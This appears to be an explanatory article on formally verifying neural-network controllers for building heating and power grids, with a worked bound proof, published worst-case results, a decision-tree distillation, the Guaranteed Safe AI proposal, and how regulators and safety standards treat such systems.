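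It provides much less evidence about the agent's decisions. If the agent proposes to start heating at 01:00 but the old timetable waits until 06:00, operators can't tell from the records whether the earlier start would have worked. They can find out by carrying out some of the proposals themselves.

### Proving a limit for a small network

Tests check one situation at a time. Neural-network verification covers a whole range of situations at once, by calculating limits that the network's output can't exceed. A very small network for the illustrative house shows how. It receives the room temperature T, has two neurons, and sets the heating power Q in kilowatts:

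h₁ = max(0, 20 − T)

h₂ = max(0, 19 − T)

Q = 6 + 6h₁ − 6h₂

Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on. An engineer wants to prove that Q stays between 6 and 12 kW whenever the room is between 18 and 20 °C.

1. The simplest method treats each neuron separately. In this range h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. Q therefore can't be lower than 6 + 0 − 6 = 0 kW or higher than 6 + 12 − 0 = 18 kW. These limits are correct but too wide to prove anything useful. They combine the value of h₁ at 18 °C with the value of h₂ at 19 °C, and the room can't be at both temperatures.
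2. The engineer splits the range at 19 °C. From 19 to 20 °C, h₂ is off, so Q = 6 + 6(20 − T), which lies between 6 and 12 kW.
3. From 18 to 19 °C, both neurons are on. Now Q = 6 + 6(20 − T) − 6(19 − T). The temperature cancels out, and Q is always 12 kW.

The two halves cover every temperature in the range, including all those that nobody would have thought to test.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for much larger networks. The program first searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it finds none, it calculates limits for the whole range, then splits the range wherever the limits are too wide. It can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once on a graphics chip. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

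Reachability analysis adds the heat balance to calculate which indoor temperatures the network's actions can lead to. With an R of 2 and an outdoor temperature between −6 and 0 °C, a house that starts anywhere from 18 to 20 °C will be between 18 and 19.4 °C an hour later. That range lies within the starting range, so the same calculation applies to every later hour. As long as the outdoor temperature stays between −6 and 0 °C, the modelled house is never below 18 °C at an hourly step.

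The range that the proof covers includes nights at −5 °C. If R is really 1.8, the house loses 12.8 kW at 18 °C on such a night, but the network can supply only 12 kW, so the house slowly cools towards 16.6 °C. The heat balance was wrong, although the proof contains no mistake and the limits on the network's output still hold.

With a large network or a complicated building, the calculated limits are usually wider than the true ones. Each hour's calculation starts from the previous hour's overly wide range, so after many hours the range may be too wide to prove anything.

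### Worst cases in power grids

The most developed work of this kind on infrastructure concerns optimal power flow, the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost without overloading generators or lines. Grid operators solve it repeatedly, and a neural network trained on past solutions can approximate the answer far faster than a conventional solver. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest errors such networks can make.

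They used a simplified, linear version of the problem on test grids with 9 to 300 nodes, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Each neural network had three layers of 50 neurons and received the demand at each node, which ranged from 60 to 100% of its maximum. The team described each neuron with an on/off variable, as in the example above, and used an optimiser to search for the demand that caused the largest violation. This took an average of about five minutes per network on a laptop.

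The table compares the worst violation of a generator's limits found in 100,000 examples with the calculated worst case. Each figure is an average over five networks for that grid.

| Grid | Maximum demand | Worst violation in the examples | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 6,254 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW |
| 57 nodes | 1,251 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
| 118 nodes | 4,242 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
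| 162 nodes | 7,239 MW | 228 MW | 1,563 MW |
| 300 nodes | 23,526 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

In the 118-node grid, the worst case is almost a quarter of maximum demand, although the neural network's average error was only 0.3%. The worst power line overload in that grid was 16 MW in the examples but 511 MW in the calculation. For the 57-node grid, the calculation showed that no demand in the range could overload a line.

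Venzke and colleagues call these results exact guarantees, which is slightly too strong. To save time, they treated more than half of the neurons as permanently on or off because those neurons never switched in the 100,000 examples. A demand outside those examples might switch one of them, so the true worst case could be larger.

The worst cases occurred at the edges of the permitted range, which suggests training a network on a wider range of demand than it will be used for. On three of the grids, training a network on demand between 60 and 100% of the maximum, but using it only between 68 and 92%, cut every worst case by more than 80%. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) reports that adding physics to the training also made worst-case violations smaller than with conventional networks.

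*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) addresses the full problem, which is nonlinear and includes voltages. The grids have 57 to 793 nodes, and the neural networks have three layers of 75 to 250 neurons. At regular intervals during training, software calculates an upper limit on how large each violation could be in the worst case. The training penalises the network for high limits as well as for ordinary errors.

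The table gives results for the networks that predict the voltage at every node. A violation of 0.10 means a voltage is outside its permitted range by 10% of the normal voltage.

| Grid | Worst in tests, ordinary training | Worst in tests, new training | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 nodes | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
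| 300 nodes | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 nodes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The proven limits fell sharply, and on the 57-node grid the team proved that no line would be overloaded. But a limit of 53 times the normal voltage almost certainly comes from a loose calculation rather than anything the network would predict. Violations in the tests hardly changed, and those for generator power got worse on three of the four grids. The new training clearly made the networks easier to check, but there is weaker evidence that it made them safer. Giraud and colleagues believe the networks also learned the permitted solutions more precisely. The team accepts that even 0.35 may be too high for widespread use.

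The proofs also leave out an important error, in how much power each consumer receives. On the 793-node grid, the neural network's voltages would deliver amounts that were wrong by about 15% on average, up from about 10% with ordinary training. Giraud and colleagues tested a second design in which the neural network chooses only the generators' settings and a conventional physical solver calculates the rest. Every consumer then receives the right amount of power. But the solver repeats its calculation until the answer settles, and existing verification tools can't analyze that process, so the team could prove limits only for the generators' settings.

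Verification researchers are starting to check whether a neural network's answers satisfy the physical equations of the grid. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a power-flow test that checks the power balance at each node, among other conditions. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) calculates limits on similar errors for a network that predicts power flows after equipment fails. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, prefers to add a layer that repairs the network's answer until it satisfies the constraints. This makes a worst-case search for violations unnecessary, provided the constraints describe the real grid.

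### Turning a learned controller into a decision tree

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) replaces a learned heating and cooling controller with a simpler one that is easier to check. The original controller tried random sequences of setpoints in a learned model and picked the best. Its choices were erratic when the team repeated the same simulated day. At one point in the day, it chose 15 °C in more than 10% of the runs and 22 °C in more than 10% of the others.

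The team ran this controller many times for each of a large number of situations, recorded its most frequent choice in each one, and fitted a decision tree to those choices. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the room is below 20 °C or whether it is windy outside, and each path through the questions ends in a setpoint. Software can work out exactly which situations follow each path.

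An and colleagues checked two rules in this way. The setpoint must be above the room's temperature when the room is too cold, and below it when the room is too warm. All 599 paths in the tree for Pittsburgh passed. In the tree for Tucson, 88 of the 1,646 paths gave too low a setpoint for a cold room, so the team replaced those 88 setpoints with the middle of the comfort range. Correcting a neural network so precisely would be much harder, because changing one weight can affect its output in many situations.

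The rules guarantee only the direction of the response. For example, if the lower comfort limit is 20 °C and the room is at 18.5 °C, a setpoint of 19 °C passes even though it is below the limit.

For rooms that are already comfortable, the team used sampling instead of proof. They drew situations resembling the historical records and used the learned model to predict whether the room would still be comfortable 15 minutes later. The model predicted that it would be in about 95% of cases. Small risks add up over many steps, although An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many. If each step had an independent 5% chance of failure, a room would have only a 13% chance of staying comfortable through a ten-hour day. Real failures probably cluster in certain conditions, so the true chance could be much higher, but the one-step test can't measure it. The test also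 relies on the same learned model that produced the tree, so it would repeat that model's mistakes.

The simpler controller saved more energy than an earlier learned controller in EnergyPlus simulations of a five-zone building in January. Compared with the building's default rules, it saved 150 kWh in Pittsburgh and 72 kWh in Tucson, while the earlier controller saved 130 and 33 kWh. The team's headline figure of 68% greater savings is roughly the average of a 15% improvement in Pittsburgh and a 121% improvement in Tucson. In these two simulations, using a controller that an engineer can read did not make control worse.

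### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proofs like these for powerful AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check that the system meets the specification according to the world model

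In the example house, the heat balance is the world model, "never below 18 °C" is the specification, and the verifier performs the calculation with the two neurons. The guarantee can be absolute or a limit on the probability of harm.

Critics object that such a proof applies only to the model and not to the real building, as the house with an R of 1.8 shows. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and needs only enough detail to support the specification. An engineer who isn't sure of R can prove the limit for every value from 1.8 to 2. This weaker proof holds only down to −3.6 °C outdoors instead of −6 °C, but it doesn't depend on knowing R exactly.

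They also propose monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. When it is −3 °C outside and 18 °C in the house, the model predicts that full power will warm the house slightly for every R between 1.8 and 2. If the temperature falls instead, the model has left something out, perhaps an open window, and a backup controller can take over. There is plenty of time for this in a house, but many grid faults are too fast, so a proof for a grid depends much more on the model being right beforehand.

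Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much assurance they can support. They place black-box learned simulators near the bottom, and models that experts have audited or derived from physical laws higher up. Machine learning may still help to write the model, as long as people can inspect the result.

Buildings are among the easier places to try this, because the physics is well known and the specification can be short. Giraud and colleagues obtained only loose limits for a grid at a single moment, and a proof for a whole grid over many hours would be much harder. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop the necessary tools, with Dalrymple as programme director. Its plans included demonstrations in areas such as balancing electricity grids.

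### What authorities ask for

In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI for a task, test it before using it on live equipment, keep people responsible for its decisions, and have a safe way to continue operating if the AI fails. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The advice isn't binding, and the agencies don't tell operators to choose physical equations over neural networks.

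The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The category therefore probably includes an agent that protects a district-heating plant from dangerous pressure, but not one that only lowers an office's heating bill.

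Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and document how accurate and robust the system is. These duties now apply from December 2027. The Act doesn't require a particular kind of model, but its definition of AI may push suppliers toward one in practice. The definition excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so an ordinary thermostat is exempt. A neural network is clearly covered. MPC with a fitted heat balance is harder to classify, and if regulators decide that it isn't AI, its supplier won't have these duties.

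Functional-safety standards set the most demanding targets. They apply to equipment that people rely on to prevent accidents, such as the controls that shut down a boiler. For protection in continuous use, the lowest safety level in the main international standard, IEC 61508, allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. An engineer would have to run one unit for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone. Suppliers therefore also need evidence from the design. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels.

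ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, sorts AI technology by whether engineers can review it with existing safety methods, with additional methods, or not at all. It doesn't rank physical models above learned ones. A heat balance with two parameters is much easier to place in the first group than a neural network with thousands of weights, but so is a small decision tree, even if all its setpoints came from a learned controller.
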